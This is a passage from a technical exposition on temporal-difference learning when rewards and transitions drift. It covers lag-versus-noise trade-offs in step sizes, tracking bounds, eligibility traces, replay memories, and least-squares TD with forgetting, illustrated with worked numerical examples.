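The delay is roughly d/η walks, so each extra state adds about 1/η walks, which is the memory of an ordinary running average. This also explains the one-state formula. A state that returns to itself behaves like an endless corridor in which rewards matter over about 1/κ steps. Correcting each step takes about 1/η updates, so the total is about 1/(ηκ) updates.

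### What multi-step returns and traces alter

A multi-step return relies less on stored estimates. It adds up the next n observed rewards before bootstrapping, so the target is r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(s′), where s′ is now the state n steps ahead. The old estimate enters with weight γⁿ instead of γ, and 1−γⁿ replaces κ in the memory formula. In the one-state example with n = 10 and η = 0.1, half the error is gone after about 10 updates instead of 69. (Returns that straddle the change still mix old and new rewards, which costs a few more steps.)

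*AdaGamma* (2026) proves a bound of this form for exact n-step updates when the discount factor itself keeps changing. If the discount never exceeds β, the eventual error is at most the movement per update divided by 1−βⁿ. For β = 0.9, the multiplier 1/(1−βⁿ) is 10 for one-step updates and about 1.5 for ten-step updates.

Eligibility traces, the mechanism behind TD(λ), get a similar effect without waiting for n rewards. The learner keeps a trace for each state it has visited, which fades by a factor of γλ per step, and each new TD error adjusts the states' values in proportion to their remaining traces. In the one-state example, the memory becomes (1−γλ)/(ηκ). With λ = 0.95 that is about 14.5 updates instead of 100, and with λ = 1 it is 1/η, the same as for the running average. In the corridor, the first walk after the change corrects 6.3% of the error in the tenth state from the end, while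 TD(0) corrects none. Both methods are noisier because their targets contain more random rewards.

Value estimates can diverge if the trace does not fade steadily from the latest state backwards. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic* (2024) tested a rule that gives credit in a short, delayed pulse, so that somewhat earlier states receive more than the latest one. The estimates diverged even though the values were stored in a table and the data came from the policy being evaluated. The rule is equivalent to giving some n-step returns negative weight, which weakens the pull towards the fixed point.

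Traces also update only the states the agent has just passed through. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on what happens in other states. Agents first learned a 25 × 4 grid with an exit at each end, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. The larger reward then dropped to 1, and the agents retrained only in a small zone around that exit, which they could not leave. They were then free to move through the whole grid, where the exit with a reward of 2 was now the right choice from most places. The regret is the sum of further training steps, each weighted by the share of test runs that failed to reach the exit with a reward of 2 in time.

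Q-learning had a regret of about 39,500 steps, and SARSA with traces (λ = 0.95) about 14,900. The two methods differ in more than traces, so traces may not explain the whole gap. An agent that learned a model of the grid and recomputed all its values at every step had zero regret. When it used the same kind of model to update only the current state's value, its regret was about 1,700. It had learned about the new reward during retraining, but its values elsewhere were still out of date. Adapting in this test means carrying new reward information to states the agent has not recently visited, as *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) explains, and TD(0) and traces have no way to do that.

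### A guarantee of staying near a base environment

Csáji and Monostori prove what they call a relaxed convergence theorem for learning in a changing environment. It covers updates of the form

Vₜ₊₁(s) = (1−ηₜ(s))Vₜ(s) + ηₜ(s)[(KₜVₜ)(s) + noise],

where Kₜ is the averaged update rule at time t, such as the right-hand side of the current Bellman equation. The noise must average zero given the past and have bounded variance. The step sizes in every state must satisfy the classic conditions, with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. Each Kₜ must also be a contraction in the supremum norm, shrinking the largest difference between any two value functions by a factor that stays below some β < 1 in the long run. For TD, β is γ.

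Pick any fixed value function V*, and let ϱ be the largest distance from it at which the moving fixed points keep turning up in the long run. The theorem guarantees that, with probability 1, the estimates eventually stay within

4ϱ/(1−β)

of V*, or arbitrarily close to that radius. The natural choice for V* is the value function of the base environment. An earlier result, *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs*, had already established near-optimal values in the long run when the transition probabilities vary within a limit. Csáji and Monostori let rewards vary too.

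The guarantee concerns distance from a fixed reference, so it doesn't ensure that the estimates track changing values. Suppose the mean reward in the one-state example alternates forever between 1 and 0.8, staying at each for a million steps. As the step sizes shrink, the estimate settles near 9, the value for a base reward of 0.9. The theorem holds even though the estimate is wrong by about 1 at nearly every moment. The theorem also doesn't bound how long settling takes. After a single lasting change, the estimates converge to the new values, but with step sizes of 1/n they could need a million updates to get halfway. Csáji and Monostori leave continuing drift and finite-time bounds to future work.

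The radius is also large. In the alternating example ϱ is 1, so the theorem allows errors of up to 40, although the correct value stays between 8 and 10. With γ = 0.99 and changes only in rewards, guaranteeing a distance of 1 would require the rewards to stay within 0.000025 of the base. And the theorem does not cover linear TD in general, because its extension to approximate values requires a projection that never increases the largest difference between two functions. Averaging over groups of states has this property, but the projection in linear TD usually does not.

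### Estimates outside the range of the fixed points

An estimate that is always pulled towards one of several fixed points can still end up far outside the range they span. Csáji and Monostori show this with two rules for updating a single number. One has its fixed point at 1 and the other at −1, and each brings any two numbers at least 10% closer together. A number on the side of a fixed point facing the other fixed point jumps across and lands 90% as far away on the opposite side. Starting from 0 and alternating the rules gives 1.9, −3.61, 5.15 and so on, until the number swings between values close to 19 and −19.

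A factor of about 1/(1−β) can therefore occur for contractions in general, but the example uses full steps. With small steps, the two pulls average out and the number settles near 0. In another simulation with more ordinary rules and noise, the estimates stayed close to the fixed points, both when two alternated and when six did.

Bellman updates for a fixed policy cannot swing like this, because raising an estimate never lowers a target. They can still push a value outside the range between its old and new correct values. Suppose state A is a dead end, where the agent stays and receives no reward, while state B leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 0 and B is worth 9. Then a road opens from A to B, and at the same moment B becomes a dead end. Both states are now worth 0, but A's targets combine the new road with B's old estimate, even though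 no route from A to the reward ever existed. If the learner updates both states at every step with η = 0.1, its average estimate for A climbs from 0 to about 6.4 after 25 updates before it starts to fall.

### Experiments on scheduling and grid worlds

Old values can still be a better starting point than none. Csáji and Monostori used a Q-learning method to schedule a few dozen jobs on 20 machines, aiming to finish the last job as early as possible. At time 100 they introduced an unexpected change: a machine breakdown, a new machine, a new job or a cancelled job. Averaged over 100 random samples, continuing from the obsolete value function was much more efficient than starting again. They suggest that typical changes in value are far smaller than the worst-case bounds allow. Similarly, in the grid with two exits, Q-learning's regret was about 68,300 steps when it learned the new task from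 scratch, against 39,500 with old values and local retraining. In both cases, much of what the agent had learned still held after the change.

Their grid-world experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its design suggests. The 10 × 10 worlds contained 10 mines. Each step cost 5, hitting a mine cost 100 and reaching the goal earned 100. At every step, the experimenters redrew the chance that the agent would move to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did, and added a random amount to the costs. SARSA's average total cost (lower is better) was as follows:

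| | No change in transitions | Random-move chance up to 0.5 | Up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in costs | −55.5 | −16.7 | 46.0 |
| Costs vary by up to 50 | −42.7 | −10.1 | 52.1 |
| Costs vary by up to 100 | −6.8 | 6.6 | 68.7 |

When the conditions are redrawn independently at every step, the agent has nothing to track. A random-move chance drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at each step has the same effect as a constant chance of 0.5, and the variation in costs only adds noise around an unchanged mean. So the transition changes made the grid harder even for an agent that knew everything about it, while the cost changes only made learning noisier. That may explain much of the difference between the two. An experiment on lag would have to hold each set of conditions fixed for a period at least comparable to the learner's effective memory.

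## The trade between lag and noise

A learner that forgets faster has less lag, but each of its estimates depends on fewer rewards and is therefore noisier. The argument that an intermediate memory is best has three premises:

1. The correct value keeps moving, so a longer memory increases the lag.
2. Individual rewards and transitions are random, so a shorter memory increases the noise error.
3. The drift and the noise stay much the same throughout, so one length of memory can suit the whole run.

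In the one-state example, the mean reward is κ times the value. A single reward divided by κ is therefore a noisy observation of the current value, correct on average. If rewards have variance σ², this observation has variance σ²/κ². Let M be the effective memory, 1/(ηκ). When the correct value moves by v at every update, the expected squared error settles at

v²M² + (σ²/κ²)/(2M−1).

The error has two parts, the squared lag and the noise error. The noise error equals the variance of a plain average of 2M−1 independent observations. Doubling the memory quadruples the squared lag and roughly halves the noise error.

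Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards have variance 1, and the mean reward moves by 0.001 per update, so the value moves by 0.01.

| Step size η | Effective memory (updates) | Squared lag | Noise error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 25.0 | 0.10 | 25.1 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.16 | 63 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| 0.30 | 33 | 0.11 | 1.52 | 1.63 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 0.01 | 5.26 | 5.27 |

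The best step size is near 0.16. Even there, the typical error is about 1.1, as much as the value moves in 110 updates.

Lengthening the memory by 1% raises the squared lag by about 2% and lowers the noise error by about 1%. At the best step size, these two changes cancel, so the noise error is about twice the squared lag. The total is fairly flat near its minimum, staying below 1.27 for any step size between 0.126 and 0.2.

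### When a premise fails

Without noise, a short memory has no disadvantage. If every reward equals its mean, the squared error at η = 1 is 0.01, and smaller steps only add lag.

Without drift, a long memory causes no lag, although it slows the correction of a poor initial guess. Shrinking the step size over time then makes sense, because the noise error can fall to zero.

A single large jump breaks the third premise. Suppose the value falls from 10 to 8 halfway through 10,000 updates and is otherwise constant, and the estimate is exactly right just before the fall. Over the remaining 5,000 updates, the best constant step size is about 0.028, which gives a summed squared error of about 1,400. A step size of 10/(25+n) at the nth update after the fall reduces the sum to about 530. It starts near 0.4, which removes the old value quickly, and ends near 0.002, which averages out the noise. But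 choosing this schedule requires knowing when the jump happened and roughly how large it was.

The case for forgetting also depends on what the learner is supposed to track. *Time-Varying Optimization for Streaming Data Via Temporal Weighting* (Ul Abrar, Michelusi and Larsson, 2025) studies a learner that minimises a weighted average of its losses on all past data. With equal weights, the learner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, even if the minimiser never converges. With weights that fade with age, the paper's bound on the error levels off above zero. Both results measure the distance to the minimiser of the weighted past losses, not to the answer that is correct now, so they don't count against forgetting when the goal is to track the current answer. Suppose the mean reward is 1 for 1,000 steps and 0.8 for the next 1,000. With equal weights and squared losses, an estimate of 0.9 then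 has practically no error by the paper's measure, although it is 0.1 above the current mean.

### A bound for any pattern of movement

The formula for the one-state example assumes steady drift. Khodadadian's theorem, from October 2026, allows many states and any pattern of movement. At each time t from 1 to T, the environment defines an averaged target

Fₜ(x) = Mₜx + bₜ,

where x is the learner's list of estimates, Mₜ is a matrix and bₜ is a list of numbers. For a table of values, Fₜ is the right-hand side of the current Bellman equation, with Mₜ = γPₜ and bₜ = Rₜ. The matrix must shrink every list of numbers by a factor of 1−κ or less, with the same way of measuring size throughout the run. Each Fₜ then has exactly one fixed point, xₜ*. The learner receives Fₜ(xₜ) plus a random error and moves its estimate a fraction η of the way there. The errors average zero, and σ² is an upper limit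 on their expected squared size.

Let W be the squared variation of the fixed points over the run. The factor τ measures correlation between successive random errors, and equals 1 when there is none. For every constant step size η up to 1, the theorem states that

Σ E‖xₜ − xₜ*‖² ≤ ‖x₁ − x₁*‖²/(ηκ) + ητσ²T/(κ(2−ηκ)) + W/(η²κ²).

The left-hand side is the expected squared tracking error, summed over all T steps. The first term on the right comes from the initial error and does not grow with T. The noise term grows with both T and the step size η. The movement term falls as 1/η², so doubling the step size divides it by four.

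The proof follows the error eₜ = xₜ − xₜ* from one step to the next. Each update multiplies the size of the old error by at most ρ = 1−ηκ, adds η times the new noise and subtracts the movement of the fixed point. These operations are linear, so the error splits into two parts that evolve separately. One starts at the initial error and accumulates only the fixed point's movements, while the other starts at zero and accumulates only the noise. The noise part has mean zero, so the expected squared error is the sum of the two parts' expected squares.

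A geometric series bounds the noise part. A random error from k updates ago has a weight of at most ηρᵏ, so the squared weights sum to at most η²/(1−ρ²), which equals η/(κ(2−ηκ)). Multiplying this by τσ² and the number of steps T gives the noise term.

For the movement part, let a be its current size and b the size of the next movement. The new size is at most ρa + b, and

(ρa + b)² ≤ ρa² + b²/(1−ρ).

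Summing this inequality over the run and rearranging gives the initial-error term and the movement term. The two sides are equal when a equals the steady lag, b/(1−ρ), so for the one-state learner under steady drift, the noise and movement terms equal the actual long-run error.

After a single jump, the movement term is much larger than the error the jump adds. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, a jump of 2 adds about 201 to the summed squared error, but the term is 40,000. The inequality is loose both at the jump and during the recovery, when the fixed point no longer moves.

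### The tuned step size

To find a good step size, Khodadadian assumes that the initial estimate is correct, which removes the first term. Replacing 2−ηκ by 1 makes the bound larger but simpler:

(τσ²T/κ)η + (W/κ²)/η².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

η = (2W/(κτσ²T))^(1/3).

If this step size is at most 1, the summed squared error is below

2(τσ²T)^(2/3) W^(1/3)/κ^(4/3).

The exact constant is about 1.89, which Khodadadian rounds up to 2. Under steady drift, W grows in proportion to T, so the average error per step stays constant. If W stays the same while the run gets longer, the average squared error falls as T^(−1/3), so making the run eight times as long halves it.

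In the running example, W/T is 0.0001 and the tuned step size is about 0.126. The bound gives an average squared error of 2.0, while the actual error at that step size is about 1.26. The gap comes mainly from replacing 2−ηκ with 1, which nearly doubles the noise term. Replacing it with 2, which is accurate for small ηκ, changes the 2 in the formula for η to a 4 and gives a step size of 0.159, almost exactly the best one.

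The formula can do badly when the movement comes in one jump, because it relies on the loose movement term. For the run of 10,000 updates in which the value falls by 2 at the midpoint, it gives a step size of 0.2, which produces a summed squared error of about 10,200. A step size of 0.02 produces an error of about 2,000.

A longer horizon calls for a larger step size. If γ rises to 0.99 and the mean reward still moves by 0.001 per update, the value moves by 0.1 per update. The best step size for the one-state learner is then about 1.6, ten times the earlier one, while the best memory stays at 63 updates. The squared error grows by a factor of 100, so the typical error grows tenfold, as do the values. But the theorem requires a step size of at most 1. At η = 1, the memory is 100 updates and the squared error is about 150, instead of the 120 at the best step size.

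The cube-root rule also applies outside TD learning. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, analysed stochastic gradient descent, which lowers an average loss by taking small steps along noisy estimates of its slope. When the minimum moves, their bound has the same kinds of terms: one for the initial error, one for noise and one for movement. The best constant step size is

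(8Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3),

where Δ limits the typical movement per step and μ is the least curvature of the loss. One-state TD is a special case with μ = κ, because its average update is a gradient step on the loss κ(V−V*)²/2. For the running example the formula gives 0.2, and the actual error is again about 1.26. With several states, TD is generally not gradient descent on any loss, so the result does not carry over directly.

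Sahu and colleagues also give a schedule for reducing a large initial error. The step size starts large, and each stage halves its gap to the tuned value. The schedules for a fixed environment instead shrink the step size towards zero.

Their main result concerns momentum, a common technique that smooths noisy updates by adding a fraction β of the previous change to each new one. Under drift, old gradients point towards where the minimum used to be. They prove that the resulting penalty in their bounds grows without limit as β approaches 1, and that some penalty is unavoidable in the worst case when drift dominates. In experiments on drifting regression problems and a small neural network, more drift or more momentum made the momentum methods track the minimum less well, while plain gradient descent was comparatively robust.

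This penalty does not always appear. For the one-state learner under steady drift, adding momentum has almost the same long-run effect on lag and noise as raising the step size to η/(1−β).

### Limits on every other method

A constant step size is a simple rule, so a more elaborate method might do better. Khodadadian tests this possibility in the one-state example with Gaussian noise, allowing q observations per round. The learner knows κ, σ², q, the first value and an upper limit W on the squared variation. It may even wait until the end of the run and use later observations to estimate earlier values. Every method still has, for some sequence of values within the limit, a summed expected squared error of at least

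(1/4096)(σ²T/q)^(2/3) W^(1/3)/κ^(4/3).

Apart from the constant, this is the bound for the tuned step size when the learner averages its q observations before each update. Dividing that average by κ gives a quantity with variance ν² = σ²/(qκ²). The lower bound requires T to be at least 16 and W to lie between 16ν²/T² and ν²T/32. The two bounds match if W is also at most κ³ν²T/2, which keeps the tuned step size at or below 1. In the running example with q = 1, these conditions allow steady drifts of up to about 0.22 per update, and a drift of 0.01 requires a run of at least 252 updates.

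The proof divides the run into blocks. In each block, the value traces a triangle, either rising or falling before it returns to its starting point. Khodadadian makes the triangles so small that the noise hides their direction. Any method then gets the direction wrong at least a quarter of the time on average, and each mistake adds at least a certain amount of squared error.

The proof uses blocks of about (ν²T/(4W))^(1/3) observations, or 63 in the running example. The best constant step size has the same effective memory. The triangles are about 0.22 high, while a single observation has a standard deviation of 10. Sixty-three observations are too few to show which way the value made such a small move, and by the time more arrive, it has moved again.

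The constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of about 8,000. In the running example, the lower bound on the average squared error is 0.00024, compared with 1.20 for the best constant step size. The result therefore shows how the worst-case error grows with noise, movement and horizon, but a better method could still have a much smaller error. Steady drift is also not the worst case, and a method that estimated and extrapolated the trend could remove most of the lag in the running example.

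### Correlated noise

Averaging removes noise more slowly when the errors in successive rewards are correlated. If the correlation between errors k steps apart is χᵏ, the factor τ is (1+χ)/(1−χ), which is 3 for χ = 0.5 and 19 for χ = 0.9.

The tuned step size shrinks by a factor of τ^(1/3), and the bound grows by a factor of τ^(2/3), or about 7.1 for τ = 19. In the running example with χ = 0.9, the best step size is about 0.06 and the total squared error is 8.2 instead of 1.2. The best memory length increases from 63 to about 160 updates because each reward adds less new information.

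Khodadadian proves that the factor τ^(2/3) is unavoidable within a narrower range, even if the learner knows how the errors are correlated. The proof requires the squared variation to be between 4τν²/T² and ν²T/(128τ²), and τ to be at most T/8. For τ = 19, the upper limit corresponds to a drift of about 0.047 per update in the running example. The bounds match only when the tuned memory is at least four times τ, so that the learner averages over a longer period than the errors last.

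If the errors last longer than the memory, the noise term overstates their effect. With η = 0.1 and τ = 1,000, the term gives a noise error of about 500, but the actual value is about 83 and can never exceed σ²/κ², which is 100. The estimate follows these errors much as it would follow a real change in the mean reward.

### The result for tables of values

Khodadadian applies the theorem to synchronous tabular TD. At every round, a simulator draws one reward and one next state from each state, and the learner updates all its estimates together. The environment may change only between rounds. With squared errors weighted by how often the policy visits each state in the long run, the bound holds with κ = 1−γ, τ = 1 and

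σ² = 2σ_R² + 2γ²Vmax².

Here σ_R² is an upper bound on the variance of the rewards, and Vmax = Rmax/(1−γ) is the largest possible value. The second term accounts for the randomness of the next state. The initial estimates must lie between −Vmax and Vmax.

These conditions exclude many ordinary learning problems:

- **Every state at every round.** An agent acting in the world observes one state at a time, and a single stream of experience needs a separate analysis.
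- **One stationary distribution.** All the transition matrices must have the same long-run visit frequencies, and these must be positive for every state. Averaging over next states then never increases the weighted error, so the same measure of distance works throughout. A walk around a ring may reverse its direction, for example, because it still visits all states equally often.
- **Changes fixed in advance.** The sequence of environments cannot depend on the learner's estimates. The guarantee therefore does not cover an agent that keeps improving its policy on the basis of those same estimates.

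The limit on the noise can also be very high. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, σ² can reach 164, of which 162 comes from the next states. If the values move by 0.01 per round, the tuned step size is about 0.023, and the bound on the average squared error is about 60. Without any learning, an estimate of 0 for every state would have a squared error of at most 100. With slightly more than twice as much drift, the bound exceeds 100. In practice the error may be far smaller, because the next states' values usually differ much less than the formula allows.

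To tune the step size, a learner must also know the noise and the squared variation, which it seldom does. Khodadadian gives a method for learners without this knowledge, but it requires extra observations of the correct values.

### A chain that switches every 5,000 steps

Khodadadian's paper contains no experiments, but the earlier *Temporal Difference Updating without a Learning Rate* (Hutter and Legg, 2008) shows the trade in a small changing environment. The environment is a row of 21 states, with γ = 0.9. At each step the process moves one state up or down with equal probability, except that from either end it always jumps to the middle. Leaving the first state gives a reward of 1. Leaving the last state gives a reward that starts at −1 and switches between −1 and 0.5 every 5,000 steps. No other transition gives a reward.

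Hutter and Legg compared TD(λ) with their own method, which sets the step size automatically. They derived it from a sum of squared differences between the estimates and the discounted rewards that followed each visit. A visit k steps ago has weight λᵏ in this sum, so their λ controls how quickly the method forgets old visits, whereas in TD(λ) it controls the eligibility traces. Because the later rewards are not yet available, their method uses its current estimate in their place, as TD does. The resulting update looks like TD(λ), but the step size depends on how often the process has recently visited the state being updated and the next state. The step is larger when the next state has been visited more often recently, because the estimate for that state is then based on more data.

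In a fixed version of the chain with 51 states and γ = 0.99, their method worked best with λ = 1, which gives old data full weight. TD(λ) with a large constant step size learned as fast as their method at first but then stopped improving. A smaller step size learned more slowly at first but gave a better final estimate. This is the same trade between lag and noise, except that the lag is in correcting the initial error rather than in tracking drift. Steps proportional to 1/t always did poorly, while steps proportional to 1/√t or 1/t^(1/3) could do well.

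When the 21-state chain switched every 5,000 steps, the best λ for their method fell to about 0.9995, which gave it an effective memory of 2,000 steps. By the end of each period, transitions from before the latest switch had about 8% of the total weight. TD(λ) worked best with a trace parameter of about 0.8 and a step size of about 0.05.

The curves show the root-mean-square error across the states over 20,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs. At each switch, Hutter and Legg also changed the correct values they measured the error against. Their method learned faster than TD(0.8) during the first half of the first period but only as fast after each later switch, and they could not explain the difference.

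A learner that forgot too slowly had poor estimates after each switch, while one that forgot too fast adapted quickly but then had poor estimates until the next switch. With a smaller λ, Hutter and Legg's method also learned faster after the later switches, but its error was higher at the end of each period. These observations fit the argument for an intermediate memory, although they did not plot the bad settings or measure lag and noise separately.

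They report the same pattern for TD(λ) when λ is too high or too low, which is harder to interpret. In the one-state example, a higher λ shortens the memory, so it should speed up recovery from a switch. Larger errors from noise might explain the poor results at high λ, but the published curves do not include the settings needed to check this.

The best memories are long partly because the process seldom reaches the last state, whose reward changes. The process takes 100 steps on average to get from the middle to either end, so it leaves the last state about once every 202 steps, or 25 times per period. Solving the Bellman equations shows that the first switch moves the last state's value from −1 to about 0.51 but changes the middle state's value by only about 0.014. With a step size of 0.05, about 28% of the error in the last state's estimate remains after 25 visits, when the next switch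 comes.

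## Old transitions in windows, replay memories and least-squares estimates

TD(0) uses each transition once and then discards it. For a given environment and discount factor, the step size determines how long old rewards affect the estimate. Many learners instead store transitions and reuse them, and they can forget old ones by deleting them or giving them less weight. But an estimate computed from a mixture of old and new transitions can be wrong in ways that an estimate from only the old or only the new ones would not be.

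### Weighting transitions by age

The age k of a transition is the number of steps since the agent recorded it, so the newest transition has age 0. The common schemes treat age as follows.

| Scheme | Weight of a transition of age k |
|---|---|
| Full history | 1 |
| Window | 1 if k is below w, otherwise 0 |
| Exponential down-weighting | μᵏ, with a forgetting factor μ just below 1 |
| Periodic restart | 1 if recorded since the last restart, otherwise 0 |
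| Replay memory of size N | equal chance in every draw if k is below N, otherwise 0 |

*Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (2020) lists earlier work on windows, exponential weights and restarts in bandit problems. In these problems, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards but does not move between states. The usual argument for a window, as *Hedging the Drift* (2019) puts it, is that observations from the distant past are obsolete.

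An average over a window of 199 observations and an exponentially weighted average with μ = 0.99 have the same mean age, 99 steps, and the same variance, so under steady drift they have the same lag and the same noise error. After a sudden change, however, the exponential average removes half of the error in 69 steps, while the window needs 100. The window removes all of the error after 199 steps, when the exponential average still has 13.5% left.

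A replay memory forgets in two stages. At every step the learner adds the newest transition, deletes the oldest, draws a minibatch of L transitions at random and averages their TD updates. Each transition stays for N steps, so the learner uses it L times on average. The estimate then lags behind the contents of the memory, which are themselves old. In the one-state example under steady drift, the lag is

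v[1/(ηκ) + (N−1)/2].

With γ = 0.9, η = 0.1 and a memory of 10,000 transitions, the estimate is about 5,100 steps out of date, compared with 100 for plain TD(0).

### Least-squares TD with age weights

A learner with stored data does not need to approach the fixed point in small steps. Least-squares TD, which Bradtke and Barto introduced in 1996, estimates the matrix A and the vector b from the data and solves for the weights directly. With an age weight ωᵢ on transition i, the estimates are

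Â = Σ ωᵢ φᵢ(φᵢ − γφᵢ′)ᵀ, b̂ = Σ ωᵢ rᵢφᵢ, θ̂ = Â⁻¹b̂,

where φᵢ and φᵢ′ are the features of the state and the next state. For a table of values, this amounts to estimating the rewards and transition probabilities from weighted counts and then solving the Bellman equation exactly.

In the one-state example, θ̂ is the weighted average reward divided by κ. Bootstrapping no longer lengthens the memory, so with μ = 0.99 the error after a change halves in 69 steps, whatever the discount factor. The difference from TD(0) is greater in the corridor, where TD(0) took 97 walks to halve the error in the tenth state from the end. Least-squares TD with weights that shrink by 10% per walk halves the error in every state in 7 walks, because it applies the new exit reward to the whole corridor at once.

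Solving the equations afresh at every step takes time proportional to K³ for K features. Xu, He and Hu (2002), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Recursive Least-Squares Methods*, reduced this to K² by updating P, the inverse of Â, instead. Their method also works with eligibility traces. Without traces, the update is

g = Pφ / [μ + (φ − γφ′)ᵀPφ]

θ ← θ + g[r + γφ′ᵀθ − φᵀθ]

P ← [P − g(φ − γφ′)ᵀP]/μ.

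The middle line is ordinary linear TD, except that g replaces the step size times the features. With the forgetting factor μ = 1, the learner weights all its data equally. Xu and colleagues took the idea of setting μ below 1 from adaptive filtering, where engineers use it for signals that change over time. In the one-state example, g settles at (1−μ)/κ, so the method becomes TD(0) with that step size. For μ = 0.99, the step size is 0.1 when γ = 0.9 and 1 when γ = 0.99. With several features, g also makes the steps larger for combinations of weights that ordinary TD rarely corrects.

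Forgetting can leave too little data to solve the equations. If the window holds fewer transitions than there are features, Â has no inverse. Even a longer window may miss a rare state. If a state receives 1% of the visits, independently at each step, a window of 100 contains no visit to it 37% of the time. Exponential weighting never fully deletes a transition, but at μ = 0.99 a transition keeps only 0.004% of its original weight after 1,000 steps. If a state goes unvisited for that long, the next visit almost alone determines its row of the equations. *Hedging the Drift* uses regularised least squares, which keeps the equations solvable by pulling poorly measured feature weights towards zero.

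### When a window beats the full history

Yang and colleagues work out how much change justifies deleting old data when estimating a single number, such as the mean reward in one state. Suppose the number has changed once, by M (here the size of the change, not the effective memory). The learner has n_o old observations and n_f fresh ones, each with noise variance σ². It weights the old average by β and the fresh average by 1−β.

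Only the old average is biased, so the combined estimate is off by βM on average. Its expected squared error is

β²M² + β²σ²/n_o + (1−β)²σ²/n_f.

The first term is the cost of stale data, and the other two are noise. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best weight:

β* = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f).

If nothing has changed, β* is the old data's share of all observations, so every observation counts equally. As M grows, β* falls towards zero.

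A learner that cannot tell old observations from fresh ones has a cruder choice. It can average all N observations, of which a fraction ρ is stale, or only the latest w, of which a fraction ρ_w is stale. The full history has an error of ρ²M² + σ²/N, and the window has an error of ρ_w²M² + σ²/w. The two are equal when M is

M* = σ √[(1/w − 1/N)/(ρ² − ρ_w²)].

The window is better above this threshold. For example, if 900 of 1,000 observations are stale, the noise variance is 1, and the window contains exactly the 100 fresh ones, the threshold is √(0.009/0.81), or about 0.105.

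| Size of change M | Error, full history | Error, clean window | Error, best mixture | Best weight β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.0030 | 0.0100 | 0.0027 | 0.73 |
| 0.105 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0055 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.0334 | 0.0100 | 0.0080 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.8110 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

At the threshold, the best mixture has little more than half the error of either simple rule. But using it requires knowing which observations are stale and how large the change was.

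That is hard to know for changes of this size. When the window contains all the fresh data and nothing else, the threshold simplifies to σ√(1/n_f + 1/n_o), which is the standard error of the difference between the fresh and old averages. A change at the threshold is therefore no larger than the typical random difference between the two averages, and a conventional 5% significance test would detect it only about 17% of the time. Deleting old data can start to help well before the change is clear from the data.

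The threshold also falls as fresh data arrive. With 900 old observations, it is about 0.32 ten steps after the change and about 0.046 after 1,000 steps. The same old data can therefore be worth keeping just after a moderate change and worth deleting later. For changes between about 0.085 and 0.141, a window of 200 observations, half of them stale, beats both the clean window and the full history.

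For least-squares TD in the one-state example, the same threshold applies to a change in the mean reward, whatever the discount factor, because dividing by κ magnifies the bias and the noise equally. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out changes in the policy, nonlinear approximation and changes in which states the data cover. They use it mainly to motivate experiments on simulated robots, where a window helped after large lasting changes but hurt when old conditions returned. The formula also leaves out an error that comes from bootstrapping, even for a table of values under a fixed policy.

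### The value function of a mixture

If a fraction β of the data comes from an old regime with A₁ and b₁, and the rest from a new one with A₂ and b₂, least-squares TD approaches the solution of

[βA₁ + (1−β)A₂]θ = βb₁ + (1−β)b₂.

This equals the weighted average of the two fixed points if the regimes share the same A, for instance when only the rewards have changed. Otherwise, it generally differs from that average.

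The same equation appears in federated learning, where several agents in different environments contribute to one shared estimate through a central server. In *SCAFFLSA*, Mangold, Samsonov and colleagues (2024) define the shared solution by averaging the environments' matrices and vectors and then solving. Each environment also has its own solution. A single agent that is in different environments at different times produces the same mixture. For its analysis, *Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a virtual environment by averaging the rewards and transition probabilities of the real ones, which gives a consistent environment that the agent may never have been in.

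This can produce a value that was never correct. In a small constructed example, episodes start in either A or B and always end, so γ can be 1.

| | Regime 1 | Regime 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Transition from A | to B, reward 0 | to a worthless state, reward 0 |
| Transition from B | episode ends, reward 0 | episode ends, reward 1 |
| Correct value of A | 0 | 0 |
| Correct value of B | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the stored data contain 50 episodes from A and 50 from B in regime 1, and 50 from A and 100 from B in regime 2. Each regime then contributes 50 transitions out of A and 100 out of B, because the regime 1 episodes that start in A also pass through B. Half of the transitions out of B give a reward of 1, so TD values B at 0.5. Half of the transitions out of A lead to B, so TD values A at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. No episode from A received a reward, so averaging the complete returns from A gives 0. The TD estimate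 is higher because it combines the regime 1 transition from A to B with the regime 2 reward at B.

If a fraction β of each state's transitions is stale, TD values A at β(1−β), which is wrong for every mixture of old and new transitions. The formula for a mean does not account for this error. A's value has not changed, so M is 0 and, by that formula, the full history is the best choice. In the earlier example of a road that opened to a new dead end, a similar false value disappeared as new transitions arrived. Here the false value is the exact solution for the stored data, so replaying those data more often brings the learner closer to it.

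Joining separate episodes also makes TD efficient in a fixed environment. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) illustrates this with a shop that tests 100 web page designs, all of which lead to the same checkout page. Few visitors buy anything, so counting the sales from each design gives noisy results. TD uses data from all visitors to estimate the chance of a sale at the checkout, then multiplies it by each design's click rate. In a simulated chain with 120 layers of five states each, TD's mean squared error was about a fifth of that from averaging complete returns. For the difference in value between two states, TD's error was up to 100 times smaller.

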